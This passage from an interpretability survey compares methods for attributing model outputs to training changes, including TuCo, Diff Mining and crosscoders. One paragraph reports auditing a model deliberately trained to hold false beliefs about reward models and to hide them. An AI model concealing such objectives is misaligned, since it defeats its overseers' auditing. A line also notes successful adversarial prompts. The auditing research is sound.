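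There was no known answer to compare the clusters with, so the check on their meaning was weaker. A program tagged the part of speech of each token and of the three before it, and a description counted as simple if one or two tags covered at least 70% of the cluster at any one of these positions. The researchers then read the ten examples nearest the cluster's centre and refined the description by hand. They don't report how often a random group of tokens would get a simple description, so it is unclear how surprising 22 out of 26 is. They also report shares of clusters rather than a total count, so it is hard to tell how much of the text the method explains.

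The paper gives inconsistent intervals, so anyone repeating the work should take them from the published code. For the addition test, the paper's list of settings gives 5 steps between measurements, but the text gives 20. For the English test, the list gives 750 steps between new directions, which would produce about 18 directions in 14,000 steps rather than 30.

### What a shared cluster supports

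Tokens in the same POLCA cluster improved together along one direction in the weights, which suggests but doesn't prove that they share a mechanism. Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that a high-curvature direction could combine many concepts, so two mechanisms that formed at the same time could end up in one cluster.

How a token's loss change is split among directions also depends on the path training took between the first and last weights, although the total change depends only on those two endpoints. Two runs could reach identical weights and produce different clusters, even though identical networks should get identical mechanism labels. A cluster is therefore best treated as a list of candidates to test on the after model.

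One suitable test is to undo the weights' movement along the cluster's direction. The labeller would measure how far the weights moved along that direction between the before and after models, then move the after model's weights back by that amount, changing nothing else. If the cluster's tokens depend on that movement, their losses should rise much more than those of similar tokens outside the cluster. Moving the weights equally far along a random direction would show how much of that rise any change of the same size would cause. The rise in each token's loss is a version of *N* for the weight change.

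Even a clear result would show only that the tokens need the same change in the weights. To show that they need the same computation, a researcher would have to find the component that performs it, such as the neurons or heads that handle carrying, and remove it on each token. Kangaslahti and colleagues ran neither test. Their ablations change parts of POLCA, such as the choice of directions, and leave the model intact. Olsson and colleagues came closest to the second test when they removed induction heads, but they started from a known mechanism rather than an unexplained cluster.

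### How far apart to place the checkpoints

If checkpoints are far apart, several acquisitions fall between them and *D* adds them up. If checkpoints are close together, each difference covers only a small part of the transition and may be smaller than the random variation in a token's loss.

Suppose a transition lowers a token's loss by 1 over 1,000 steps, while general improvement lowers it by another 0.1 per 1,000 steps. The token's loss varies randomly by about 0.2 at each checkpoint, so the difference between two checkpoints varies by about 0.28.

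| Gap between checkpoints | Fall due to the transition | Fall due to other learning | Random variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 steps | 1 | 0.1 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 steps | 1 | 1 | 0.28 |

The best gap is just long enough to contain the whole transition. At 100 steps the noise is nearly three times the signal, and at 10,000 steps half of the fall in loss is unrelated to the transition. Averaging the loss over five checkpoints on each side would cut the random variation to about 0.13 if it were independent between checkpoints. Neighbouring checkpoints often share some of the same oscillation, so the actual reduction would be smaller.

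Checkpoint spacing varied widely among Olsson and colleagues' models. They saved the small models every 50 steps, or about every 50 million tokens, which gave about 40 checkpoints during the transition from roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens. They saved the full-scale models each time the number of steps doubled. For most of these models, the checkpoints nearest the transition came at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one fell inside the transition window of 2.5 to 5 billion. Comparing the checkpoints on either side of that window would attribute to induction heads everything the model learned from more than 6 billion tokens.

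The public Pythia checkpoints were too far apart between steps 1,000 and 10,000 for Lee and colleagues to follow the formation of induction heads, so they trained a new copy and saved it every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. They treat the copy as a separate training run because it saw the data in a different order and ran on different hardware. Labels from such a copy apply only to that copy. They can help researchers decide which training steps to examine in the public model, but labelling the public model's tokens requires separate ablations on that model.

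When nobody knows where the transitions are, it is again safest to save checkpoints often and choose the pairs later. The average loss is a poor guide to where transitions occur, as the late breakthroughs in the addition model show. Per-token loss curves are a better guide. Each cluster should have its own before and after checkpoints, because a single pair for all clusters would suit some transitions and miss others. Repeating the comparison with half the gap and then twice the gap shows which labels depend on the spacing.

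This may be impractical for large models because it requires frequent checkpoints. POLCA needs the slope of each token's loss at every checkpoint, as well as the directions of highest curvature, and Kangaslahti and colleagues expect that larger models would have fewer checkpoints and therefore less signal for clustering. Random directions take less compute and gave a carry cluster that was nearly as pure, but they miss most of the late breakthroughs. With few checkpoints, a labeller would do better to choose one mechanism with a known test, such as copying repeated random tokens, and use that test to find the last checkpoint before the mechanism appears and the first one after.

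## Scoring how much fine-tuning contributed to one response

Researchers studying fine-tuning don't have to search for a transition, because the base model and the fine-tuned model already serve as the before and after. Developers of open models often publish both, so a researcher can run them on the same text and ask how much fine-tuning contributed to one response.

Output comparison measures how much the model's predictions differ before and after fine-tuning. Tuning Contribution (TuCo) measures how much the fine-tuned layers add to the model's internal state as it makes a prediction. The two scores can disagree, and only output comparison tests whether the answer would have been different without fine-tuning.

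### Comparing predictions token by token

The fine-tuned model writes a response. The researcher then gives the base model the same prompt and response, and records the probability it assigns to each token of the response. For each token, the before/after difference *D* is the logarithm of the ratio of the fine-tuned model's probability to the base model's.

Adding *D* over all the tokens gives the log ratio of the probabilities that the two models assign to the whole response. This sum can be large even when most of the single values are near zero, because the base model scores each token given the fine-tuned model's earlier tokens. For example, the base model may be very unlikely to open a response with "I'm sorry, but", yet once those words are in place, it may give the rest about the same probability as the fine-tuned model does. *D* is then near zero from the fourth word on, but the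 sum still includes the large values at the start.

Averaging *D* over a response hides such tokens. If ten tokens in a 200-token response have a *D* of 2 and the other 190 have a *D* of 0.01, the sum is 21.9 but the average is 0.11, so every token's value is worth saving.

Many researchers use ranks instead. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025) calls a token "unshifted" if it is the base model's first choice, "marginally shifted" if it is the second or third, and "shifted" if it ranks lower. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) found that 77.7% of the tokens in Llama-2-chat's responses were the base model's first choice and 92.2% were in its top three. Most of the shifted tokens were stylistic, while most tokens that carried factual knowledge were unshifted.

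Another measure, the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, compares the models' probabilities for all possible tokens, not just the chosen one. It averages the two sets of probabilities, measures how far each set is from that average, and takes the mean of the two distances. It runs from 0 for identical predictions to 0.69 for predictions with no token in common. The examples below assume that the probabilities of the unchosen tokens keep the same proportions to one another in both models.

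| Base probability | Fine-tuned probability | *D* | JS divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.69 | 0.0001 |

In the first row, the token may already have been the base model's first choice, so it would be classed as unshifted by rank even though the fine-tuned model assigns it a much higher probability. In the last row, *D* is as large as in the second, but fine-tuning has hardly changed what the model is likely to write. *D* suits tokens the model produced, while JS divergence is better for finding positions where the model might have written something else.

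### How few tokens change

Reinforcement learning can leave most of a model's predictions almost unchanged. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. One was trained with DAPO and the other with SimpleRL, which restricts changes to the model more tightly. The team had each trained model write 32 answers to every problem in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, then ran the base model on the same text.

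The JS divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model, which trains it to imitate given answers, changed many more positions. So only some fine-tuning methods change few tokens.

Divergence was highest on average near the start of a response and rose slightly again near the end. The early peak fits the idea that the first few tokens set a direction that the base model would also follow once given them. Divergence also varied between occurrences of the same word, so a list of affected words can't replace a score for each position. For example, "the" was among the most common tokens at high-divergence positions, but most of its occurrences had low divergence.

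Comparing token ranks would have missed some of the largest changes, because at about 30% of the positions where the divergence was above 0.1, the trained model's first choice was also the base model's. At these positions, the base model's top three tokens included over 80% of DAPO's first choices and over 90% of SimpleRL's. Training mostly changed the order and odds of tokens that were already likely under the base model.

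The team also tested whether the changed positions mattered. They let one model write an answer but took the next token from the other model wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. The table gives the results on AIME 2024, counting only swaps that changed the token.

| Tokens inserted | Changed per answer | Share of answer | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
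| SimpleRL's, into base answers | 38 | 3.86% | 8.23% | over 25% |
| Base model's, into SimpleRL answers | 29 | 5% | 25.52% | below 8.3% |
| DAPO's, into base answers | 280 | 7.8% | 8.23% | over 44% |
| Base model's, into DAPO answers | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

Inserting the trained model's tokens tests whether those choices are sufficient, and removing them tests whether they are necessary. As a group, the choices passed both tests. This is much stronger evidence than the divergences alone, because it links the changed predictions to whether the final answer is correct.

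It doesn't show that every changed token mattered. The base model's replacements were mostly plausible, and many would have seemed interchangeable with the originals to a human reader, but they still changed how the rest of the answer went. To label one token in one answer, a researcher could swap only that token, let the fine-tuned model finish the answer many times, and compare the share of correct results with the share when the original token stays. This would take a lot of compute for long answers, so it makes sense to start with the tokens that have the largest *D*.

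### Diff Mining describes the fine-tune as a whole

Comparing outputs can also help a researcher who has no idea what a model learned in fine-tuning. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, search for tokens that fine-tuning makes more likely across a large sample of ordinary text. For a token *v* and a context *x*, meaning the text so far, they compute

Δ(*v*, *x*) = fine-tuned model's logit for *v* − base model's logit for *v*

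Their simpler version then works as follows, with the settings they recommend.

1. Take 1,000 passages of general text and stop at each of the first 30 positions, which gives 30,000 contexts.
2. Compute Δ in each context for every token in the vocabulary.
3. List the 100 tokens with the largest increase in each context.
4. Count how many lists each token appears on, and keep the 100 tokens with the highest counts.

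The method relies on traces that fine-tuning leaves even on unrelated text. In one test, Kocher and colleagues used a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then trained to hide them. (Reward models score a language model's outputs during training.) The tokens the method produced related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate", for example, matched the belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, and "Kotlin" matched one about code in that programming language. Some matches are looser. The team linked "math" to a belief about reassuring users that math can be difficult, though few people would guess that belief from the token.

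The final list can't label an example because counting discards the contexts. A token that appears on 6,000 of the 30,000 lists gets the same count whichever 6,000 they are. The list also depends on the sample text, since words for colours appeared only when the team used Spanish or multilingual passages.

Going back to Δ for a single context doesn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose the most likely token has a logit of 10 in both models and the logit for "chocolate" rises from −5 to −2. "Chocolate" may then have the largest Δ in that context, although its probability is still less than one in 100,000 and the output hasn't changed. Kocher and colleagues consider this sensitivity to unlikely tokens a strength, and it is one for auditing a model. To label an output, however, the researcher should take Δ for the token the model produced and subtract Δ for the most likely alternative. The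 result is the change in the produced token's logit lead over that alternative.

A second version of Diff Mining comes closer to scoring examples. It uses non-negative matrix factorization, a method for finding topics in documents, to sort the boosted tokens into groups that tend to rise together. On a model trained on false facts about both cake baking and comments in Python code, it found separate groups for baking, coding, and the capitalized headings in the training documents. The factorization also gives each context a weight for each group. Kocher and colleagues use the groups to describe the fine-tune, but the weights could show which contexts a given part of the training affects most. Showing that the output depends on that part would still require a test.

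### Following the fine-tune through the layers

Fine-tuning can change how a model computes a prediction without changing the prediction itself. *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) measures such changes in transformers, which build their predictions layer by layer. At each position in the text, the model holds a list of numbers called its state. Each layer uses the state to compute an update and adds that update to the state. The model then converts the final state into logits.

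TuCo splits what each layer adds into two parts.

1. Run the fine-tuned model on the prompt and save the state that enters each layer.
2. Feed each saved state to the base model's version of that layer. What this version adds is the pretraining component.
3. Subtract the pretraining component from what the fine-tuned layer added. The remainder is the fine-tuning component.
4. Add up each component over all the layers, using only the state at the prompt's last token. Call the totals *P* for pretraining and *F* for fine-tuning.
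5. Compute the fine-tuning share of the two sizes:

TuCo = ‖*F*‖ / (‖*P*‖ + ‖*F*‖)

The size ‖*F*‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in *F*. For any kind of fine-tuning, the final state is exactly the starting state plus *P* plus *F*. The calculation takes about as much compute as running a model twice. Nuti and colleagues use only the last token because the model predicts what comes next at that position, and including the rest of the prompt would dilute the score.

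TuCo therefore describes the model just before it writes the first token of its response. To score a whole response, a researcher could compute TuCo at each position in the finished text. As with *D*, saving all the values would be better than averaging them.

### A worked example

In a simple example, a model has two layers and its state is a single number that starts at 1. Layer one adds 2 in the base model and 3 in the fine-tune. Layer two adds half its input in the base model, and 1.5 less than half its input in the fine-tune.

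| | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Pretraining component | Fine-tuning component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Layer one adds | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Layer two adds | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | −1.5 |
| End, or total | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4 | −0.5 |

Both models end at 4.5, so comparing their outputs shows no difference. But *P* is 4 and *F* is −0.5, which makes TuCo 0.5/4.5, or about 0.11. Fine-tuning changed both layers, and the score reflects this even though the final state is the same.

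Layer two's pretraining component is 2, but the base model's second layer adds only 1.5 when that model runs on its own. The extra 0.5 arises because fine-tuning had already raised the state from 3 to 4, yet TuCo counts it as pretraining. In a full transformer, this also happens across positions, because a base layer can read earlier tokens' states that fine-tuning has altered. The pretraining component therefore differs from what the base model would have added on its own, and the score can understate the influence of fine-tuning in early layers.

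### When the contributions cancel

The fine-tuning components in the example are 1 and −1.5. TuCo adds them before taking the size of the sum, so they mostly cancel and the score leaves out most of the change. If the fine-tuned layer two instead adds half its input minus 1, the components are 1 and −1, so *F* and TuCo are both 0. But the fine-tuned model then ends at 5 and the base model at 4.5, so fine-tuning did change the result.

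| Fine-tuned layer two adds | Fine-tuning components | Final state, fine-tuned | Final state, base | TuCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| half its input | 1 and 0 | 6 | 4.5 | 0.20 |
| half its input − 1 | 1 and −1 | 5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| half its input − 1.5 | 1 and −1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.11 |

If the model answers "yes" when the final state is above 4.7, the middle row is a "yes" that depends on fine-tuning and has a TuCo of 0. The last row is a "no" that the base model would also have given, and its TuCo is higher.

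A score of exactly zero is unlikely, because a real state has thousands of entries and two contributions cancel fully only if they are opposite in every one. Partial cancellation is probably common, because later layers often remove information that earlier ones wrote. Adding up the sizes of the layers' components, rather than the components themselves, would avoid this. The middle row would score 2/6, or about 0.33, and the last row 2.5/6.5, or about 0.38. But that is a different score, and the published tests of TuCo don't apply to it.

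Nuti and colleagues considered a version that is less prone to cancellation. It computes the fine-tuning share of the running totals after each layer and takes the largest. In the middle row it would be 1/3, from layer one. They prove that if this largest share is small, the two models' final states must be close. They chose the share after the last layer instead so that the pretraining and fine-tuning shares add up to 100%. In one of their examples, both components add the same amounts to the state, but fine-tuning does so in earlier layers. The largest share is then 100%, while TuCo is 50%. The 50% seems a fairer description.

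The guarantee doesn't carry over to TuCo, as the middle row shows. It is also very loose, because it contains a factor of (1 + *B*) to the power of the number of layers, where *B* limits how strongly a layer's output can react to its input. With *B* = 1 and 32 layers, this factor is over four billion.

The paper's two-layer example of a hidden change is faulty. Nuti and colleagues intend both models to reach the same final state, but under their definitions, the base model ends at twice the example's vector and the fine-tuned model ends at zero.

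### Chat against web text

TuCo should be higher on the kind of text that developers use for fine-tuning than on the kind they use for pretraining. To check this, Nuti and colleagues measured TuCo on 97-token passages from web pages and on conversations between a person and an assistant. The table gives the AUROC for using higher TuCo to identify the conversations.

| Fine-tuned model | AUROC |
|---|---|
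| Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B | 1.0 |
| Vicuna V1.5 7B and 13B | 0.99 |
| Mistral V0.1 7B | 0.98 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.93 |
| Mistral V0.2 7B | 0.89 |
| Zephyr Gemma V0.1 7B | 0.63 |

The score separates the two kinds of text almost perfectly in most of the models and poorly in Zephyr Gemma. The paper's text mentions two models below 0.80, but its results show only one. In several models, the score is lower on adversarial prompts that succeeded than on other prompts.

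This is a reasonable first check, but an easy one to pass. Conversations and web passages differ in layout, subject and tone, and fine-tuning may change a model's state whenever the text looks like a chat. A high TuCo could then reflect only the chat format. A harder test would compare prompts with the same format and subject, where fine-tuning changed only some of the answers.

### Turning the fine-tuning component up and down

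The second check is a causal one. Nuti and colleagues multiplied the fine-tuning component by a factor α in every layer as the model ran, so that each layer added

pretraining component + α × fine-tuning component

Setting α = 1 gives the fine-tuned model. They tried seven values from 0.75 to 1.25 on the same nine models, using 23 sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about beliefs and personality, and the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. To avoid fitting α to the test questions, they chose it on four-fifths of the questions and measured its effect on the rest.

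Choosing α to increase agreement with a belief or trait raised that agreement by 1.55 to 5.18% on average, depending on the model. Some effects were much larger, and raising α to 1.25 in Llama 2 13B increased its agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. On MMLU, adjusting α significantly improved accuracy in 71% of the tests. Choosing α to reduce agreement also worked, but the paper's text gives average falls of up to 25%, while its breakdown by behaviour gives at most about 13%.

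These results show that the fine-tuning component affects what a model answers, so its size isn't arbitrary. But they are averages over many questions, so they don't show that a high TuCo on one question means the answer depends on fine-tuning. Nuti and colleagues don't report whether the questions with the highest TuCo were the ones whose answers changed.

### A changed state and a dependent answer

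TuCo measures how much fine-tuning changed the model's state, but not whether the answer depends on what fine-tuning taught. Its formula has no term for the answer. The size of *F* includes changes in every direction, even those that don't affect which token scores highest, and a small change in the right direction can be enough to switch an answer.

In another experiment, Nuti and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a series of harmless questions, each followed by the answer "No", and then asked whether it would rain. As they added more examples, TuCo rose at first, even though the difference between the base and fine-tuned models' final states fell and the model's answer stopped changing. They interpreted the rise as greater activity in circuits that fine-tuning had created. This may be right, but a base model can also continue a row of "No"s by copying the pattern, so the answer probably didn't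 need those circuits.

Setting α to 0 tests the second claim directly. Every layer then adds only what the base version would add, so the fine-tuned model becomes the base model again, provided that fine-tuning changed nothing outside the layers. So if the label "new mechanism" covers everything that fine-tuning changed, including the other changes that usually distort *D*, necessity *N* equals *D*.

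Output comparison is therefore the better basis for a label, and it takes less compute. TuCo is more useful for choosing examples to examine. If TuCo is high and *D* is near zero, fine-tuning may have given the model a second route to an answer it could already produce, which would make the example overdetermined, or the changes may not have affected the answer. A sufficiency test would normally distinguish these cases, but it isn't practical here because the fine-tuning component is a correction to what the base layers add. A model that received only the corrections would reach states unlike any that occurred in training.

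A researcher can partly address this by measuring *F* in the direction that matters for the answer. Because the final state is the sum of the starting state, *P* and *F*, the researcher can calculate how much each adds to the gap between the answer's score and that of the strongest alternative, if the scaling that many models apply to the final state is held fixed. A large positive share from *F* would show that fine-tuning pushed towards this answer, and a share near zero would suggest that the movement was irrelevant to it. The method follows from the decomposition, but like TuCo, it attributes knock-on effects to pretraining.

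Values of α between 0 and 1 can show how strongly an answer depends on the fine-tuning component. If one answer changes when α drops to 0.9 and another changes only at 0.2, the first needs the component at nearly full strength. These intermediate models never went through training, so an answer could change twice as α decreases, and checking several values helps catch this.

Ben Baruch, Biham and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Prompt Inference Mitigates Rare-Class Suppression in Imbalanced VLM Finetuning*, used both the score and the rescaling. They fine-tuned models that classify images by generating text, using many training images for some classes and very few for others. The models did worse on the rare classes with the prompt used in fine-tuning than with one that described the classes in other words. On a set of food photographs, the models recognized 65.7% of the images in rare classes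 with the original prompt and 71.7% on average with a different one.

TuCo was lower with the different prompts, which suggested that they made the model rely less on its lopsided training. To test this, Ben Baruch and colleagues reduced the fine-tuning component step by step from full strength to zero, and the advantage of changing the prompt shrank substantially. That supports their explanation, but the result at zero is weak evidence. A base model has no "original" prompt, so the advantage averaged over all the prompts must be zero at that point, unless training also changed parts outside the rescaled layers. How quickly the advantage shrinks at intermediate strengths is more informative.

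All of these scores treat fine-tuning as a single mechanism. A fine-tune may teach a model to be polite, to follow a format and to refuse certain requests, and a large *D* doesn't show which of these produced an answer. Separating them requires changing only part of the model, for example by swapping individual layers between the base model and the fine-tune.

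## Finding which parts of the fine-tuned model carry the change

Fine-tuning may add a mechanism, strengthen one that the base model already had, or change which inputs the model uses it on. Researchers have to look inside both models to distinguish these cases, because strengthening an old mechanism raises the before/after difference *D* just as adding a new one would.

### Evidence that fine-tuning reuses old mechanisms

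Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied the task of remembering what is in a box. The prompt gives the contents of seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F", and ends with "Box F contains the". They compared the base model Llama-7B with three fine-tunes. To find the attention heads that do the task in the base model, they replaced the signals between pairs of components with signals from a scrambled prompt and looked for the largest drops in the probability of the right answer. After pruning, 72 heads remained. They then left those heads intact in each model and set every other head to its average output.

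| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, base model's 72 heads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same number of heads got almost nothing right. In the arithmetic fine-tunes, the old heads did better than the whole base model, which suggests that fine-tuning strengthened the existing mechanism. Reaching 82% took additional heads. When Prakash and colleagues searched the arithmetic fine-tunes from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included roughly all of the base model's 72. The extra heads did the same jobs as the old ones, so the larger circuits use the same method with more heads.

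In all four models, some heads find the position of the right object in the list, and others use that position to fetch the object. When Prakash and colleagues copied the output of the fetching heads from the arithmetic fine-tunes into the base model, the base model matched the fine-tunes' accuracy. The improvement therefore appears in the output of these heads, but it may start in earlier layers, because the copied output also carries the effects of any changes there.

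In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small models whose old mechanism they knew. They trained a transformer to count how often a letter, usually *a*, appeared in a string, then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had one more *b* than *a*, so a model could count the *a*s and add one without learning to count *b*s. They call a small change like "add one" a wrapper around the old mechanism.

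For a string with four *a*s and five *b*s, the wrapper and a true count of *b* both give 5. For four *a*s and two *b*s, the wrapper still gives 5, but the true count is 2. Models that had rarely counted *b* in pretraining generally did well only on strings with one more *b* than *a*, as a wrapper would. Removing 5 to 15 neurons from models fine-tuned at a low learning rate restored their ability to count *a* and worsened their performance on the new task.

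An answer produced this way is a joint example, because it needs both the old counting mechanism and the new step.

Jain and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning could delete an ability from models that write simple children's stories. They fine-tuned models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. Before this retraining, one model put twists in 12% of its stories, the same share as a control model that had never learned to write them. After both models were trained on twists for 30 steps, the first used them in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. This gap suggests that the ability had survived fine-tuning even though the model was hardly using it.

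Their results also show that old mechanisms don't always survive fine-tuning intact. Higher learning rates changed them more, especially when the old ability was a poor fit for the new task. A labeller should therefore not assume that one fine-tuned model contains only a wrapper just because another did.

Later studies have found a similar variety. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites cases where fine-tuning reused what was already in the model to answer from supplied text, and one where training on pairs of better and worse answers bypassed an old ability but left it in place. *Constructive Circuit Amplification* (2025) also cites evidence that fine-tuning often strengthens existing circuits. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) considers the general claim unproven, since much of the evidence comes from toy models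 or single circuits. That fine-tuning strengthened an existing circuit is a reasonable first guess, but it needs to be tested for each mechanism.

One test is to find the components that produce an answer in the fine-tuned model and remove the same components from the base model. If this also makes the answer less likely in the base model, the mechanism was probably there before fine-tuning. TuCo can't be used to distinguish new mechanisms from strengthened old ones. Its score includes the extra output of strengthened old circuits, although Nuti and colleagues motivate it by imagining that fine-tuning adds new circuits to the old ones.

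### Crossing the layers of the two models

Researchers can also locate a change without first finding a circuit. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) joined the early layers of one model to the late layers of the other.

1. Give both models the same prompt and let each write its most likely token at every step. Stop at the first position where they choose different tokens.
2. Cut both models at the same layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, Zhou cut at layer 19.
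3. Run each model's early layers on the text so far, then pass each resulting state through each model's late layers. This gives four combinations, two of which are the original models.
4. In each combination, subtract the logit of the base model's token from the logit of the fine-tune's token. Call the result the margin, *Y*(early, late).

The effect of swapping in the fine-tuned late layers is then measured twice:

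effect on base state = *Y*(base, tuned) − *Y*(base, base)

effect on tuned state = *Y*(tuned, tuned) − *Y*(tuned, base)

The interaction is the effect on the tuned state minus the effect on the base state. If it is positive, the fine-tuned late layers work better with the early layers they were trained with. Zhou used the fine-tune's final output step in all four combinations, so differences in that step can't affect the comparison.

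These made-up margins show how the four runs could label one example.

| What the fine-tune's token needs | Base early, base late | Base early, tuned late | Tuned early, base late | Tuned early, tuned late | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned late layers | −2 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Tuned early layers | −2 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | −2 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| Either | −2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | −3 |

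The interaction isn't enough to label an example, because it is zero whether the change is entirely in the late layers or entirely in the early ones. A positive interaction also doesn't prove that the token needs both halves. If the margins are −2 for the base model, 1 with only the late layers tuned, −1 with only the early layers tuned and 6 for the full fine-tune, the interaction is 4, yet the tuned late layers are enough to beat the base model's token. A labeller should therefore first check which mixed models rank the fine-tune's token above the base model's. The example is joint between the two halves if neither does, and overdetermined if both do.

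### How much the late layers depend on the early ones

Large changes in the late layers don't always depend heavily on changes in the early ones. In OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics, the late layers can raise the margin on a typical mathematics prompt without the fine-tuned early layers. They raised the average margin on these prompts by 3.43 logits when they received the base model's early state and by 3.28 when they received the fine-tuned model's. The difference, which is the interaction, was −0.15 logits and not clearly different from zero.

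Other fine-tunes of the same base model depended much more on their own early layers. On the same 1,400 prompts, the average interaction was −0.54 for OpenMath2, 1.57 for Meta's instruction-following version and 2.20 for the final version of Tulu, an openly documented series of fine-tunes. In a separate comparison of five base models with their instruction-following versions, the average ranged from 1.25 for Llama to 2.53 for Mistral.

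Further training doesn't always create such dependence. Zhou trained one copy of the Llama base model further on computer code and another on biomedical text. Both got better at predicting text in their subject, but their interactions on the common prompts were within 0.02 of zero. The biomedical version had an interaction of 0.28 on biomedical prompts, so the prompts used to measure the interaction should resemble the examples that need labels.

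These averages can't be used to label a single example, but Zhou also counted how often the top token changed across the five pairs. With the base model's early state, swapping in the fine-tuned late layers was enough to move the fine-tune's token into first place in 22.3% of cases. With the fine-tuned early state, changing the late layers changed the top token in 52.9% of cases, so early changes alone were enough to produce the fine-tune's top token in the other 47.1%. Zhou doesn't report how many cases fall into both groups, so we can't tell how common overdetermination is.

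A controlled experiment shows that models can learn the same answers but divide the computation differently. Zhou trained pairs of fine-tunes to answer in plain text, in JSON or XML (two standard data formats), or with the answer reversed. In each pair, one model learned to follow ordinary instructions and the other learned made-up codes such as "DAX". Everything else was the same, including the target responses. The interaction was 5.56 logits higher with the codes for Qwen3-4B and 4.18 logits higher for Llama-3.1-8B, and it was higher with the codes in all six pairs of runs.

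Zhou suggests that an ordinary instruction already puts the base model into a suitable state, while the early layers must learn what a made-up code means. This would fit the distinction between strengthening an old mechanism and adding a new one, but the experiment doesn't identify either. The absolute values also varied a lot. With Llama, two of the three models trained on codes still had negative interactions, so researchers can't use the sign of the interaction to label a mechanism as new.

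The method has other limits for labelling. The average interaction fell from 1.80 with a cut halfway through the models to 0.34 with a cut before the last layer, so the label may depend on where the researcher cuts. Mixed models can also reach states that neither original model would. Examples where both models give the same answer provide no disagreement to test. For those, a researcher could instead compare the answer with its strongest rival, as Zhou did in the controlled experiment. The choice of rival matters. Zhou's original rule picked the same rival for both models in a pair in only 2 of 468 test cases, and Zhou had to replace it.

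### Learning one set of features for both models

Crossing layers can't separate several mechanisms in the same half of a model. A crosscoder tries to do so by breaking both models' internal states into features, each of which ideally stands for one recognizable concept. It is a small network that researchers train on the states of both models at the same layer while they read the same text. For each input *x*, it gives feature *j* one strength, *f*ⱼ(*x*), and two directions, one for each model:

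base state ≈ sum of *f*ⱼ(*x*) × base directionⱼ

tuned state ≈ sum of *f*ⱼ(*x*) × tuned directionⱼ

Each sum also includes a constant. Training makes the sums match the real states while keeping most feature strengths at zero. A feature whose base direction has a length near zero contributes almost nothing to the reconstruction of the base model's states, and researchers have taken this as a sign that fine-tuning introduced the feature.

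The usual score compares the two lengths:

score = ½ × (1 + (tuned length − base length) / larger length)

A score of 0.5 means the lengths are equal. Minder and colleagues call a feature shared if its score is between 0.4 and 0.6, and exclusive to the fine-tune if it is at least 0.9. A feature with a length of 2 in the fine-tuned model and 0.1 in the original scores 0.975 and counts as exclusive. If the lengths are 2 and 1, the score is 0.75, which falls in neither class. Fine-tuning may have strengthened such a feature.

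To label an example, a researcher could run both models on it and record the strength of the feature at every position. Minder and colleagues found that the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, has a feature for questions about experiences and emotions. Its strength was 57.1 for "When were you scared?" and 15.7 for "When are people scared?" A cut-off between these values would mark only the first question, which is about the model itself, as a candidate for the mechanism.

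The strength shows that the feature was active, but not that the answer depended on it. To test whether it did, the researcher can subtract the feature's contribution from the fine-tune's state and compute necessity, *N*. The subtraction should cover every position, not only the words of the response, because about 40% of the features exclusive to the chat model were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

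### Features wrongly marked as exclusive

A feature can appear exclusive to the fine-tune even though the base model has it too. The standard crosscoder adds a penalty for each active feature, equal to its strength times the sum of its two direction lengths. Minder and colleagues identified two errors that this penalty can cause:

- **Shrinkage.** If a feature matters less in the base model, the penalty can push its base direction to zero. The base model still contains the feature, but the crosscoder leaves it out of the reconstruction.
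- **Decoupling.** The crosscoder may use one feature for a concept in the fine-tune and a different feature, or several, for the same concept in the base model. If both directions have a length of 1, a shared feature costs twice its strength. Two separate features with the same strength cost that strength once each, so the penalty gives no reason to prefer the shared one.

Latent scaling is their check for both errors. It calculates how much of the feature's tuned direction best fits the real base states, then does the same for the tuned states. The base amount divided by the tuned amount is near 0 if the feature is specific to the fine-tune and near 1 if both models have it equally. To tell the errors apart, they calculate this ratio separately on what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, where a high value suggests shrinkage, and on what it did reconstruct, where a high value suggests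 decoupling. They accept a feature as specific if these ratios are below 0.2 and 0.5 respectively.

The standard crosscoder marked 3,176 features as exclusive to the Gemma chat model, and most of them failed this check. Minder and colleagues also trained a version called BatchTopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest features across each batch of text. Most of the features it marked as exclusive passed.

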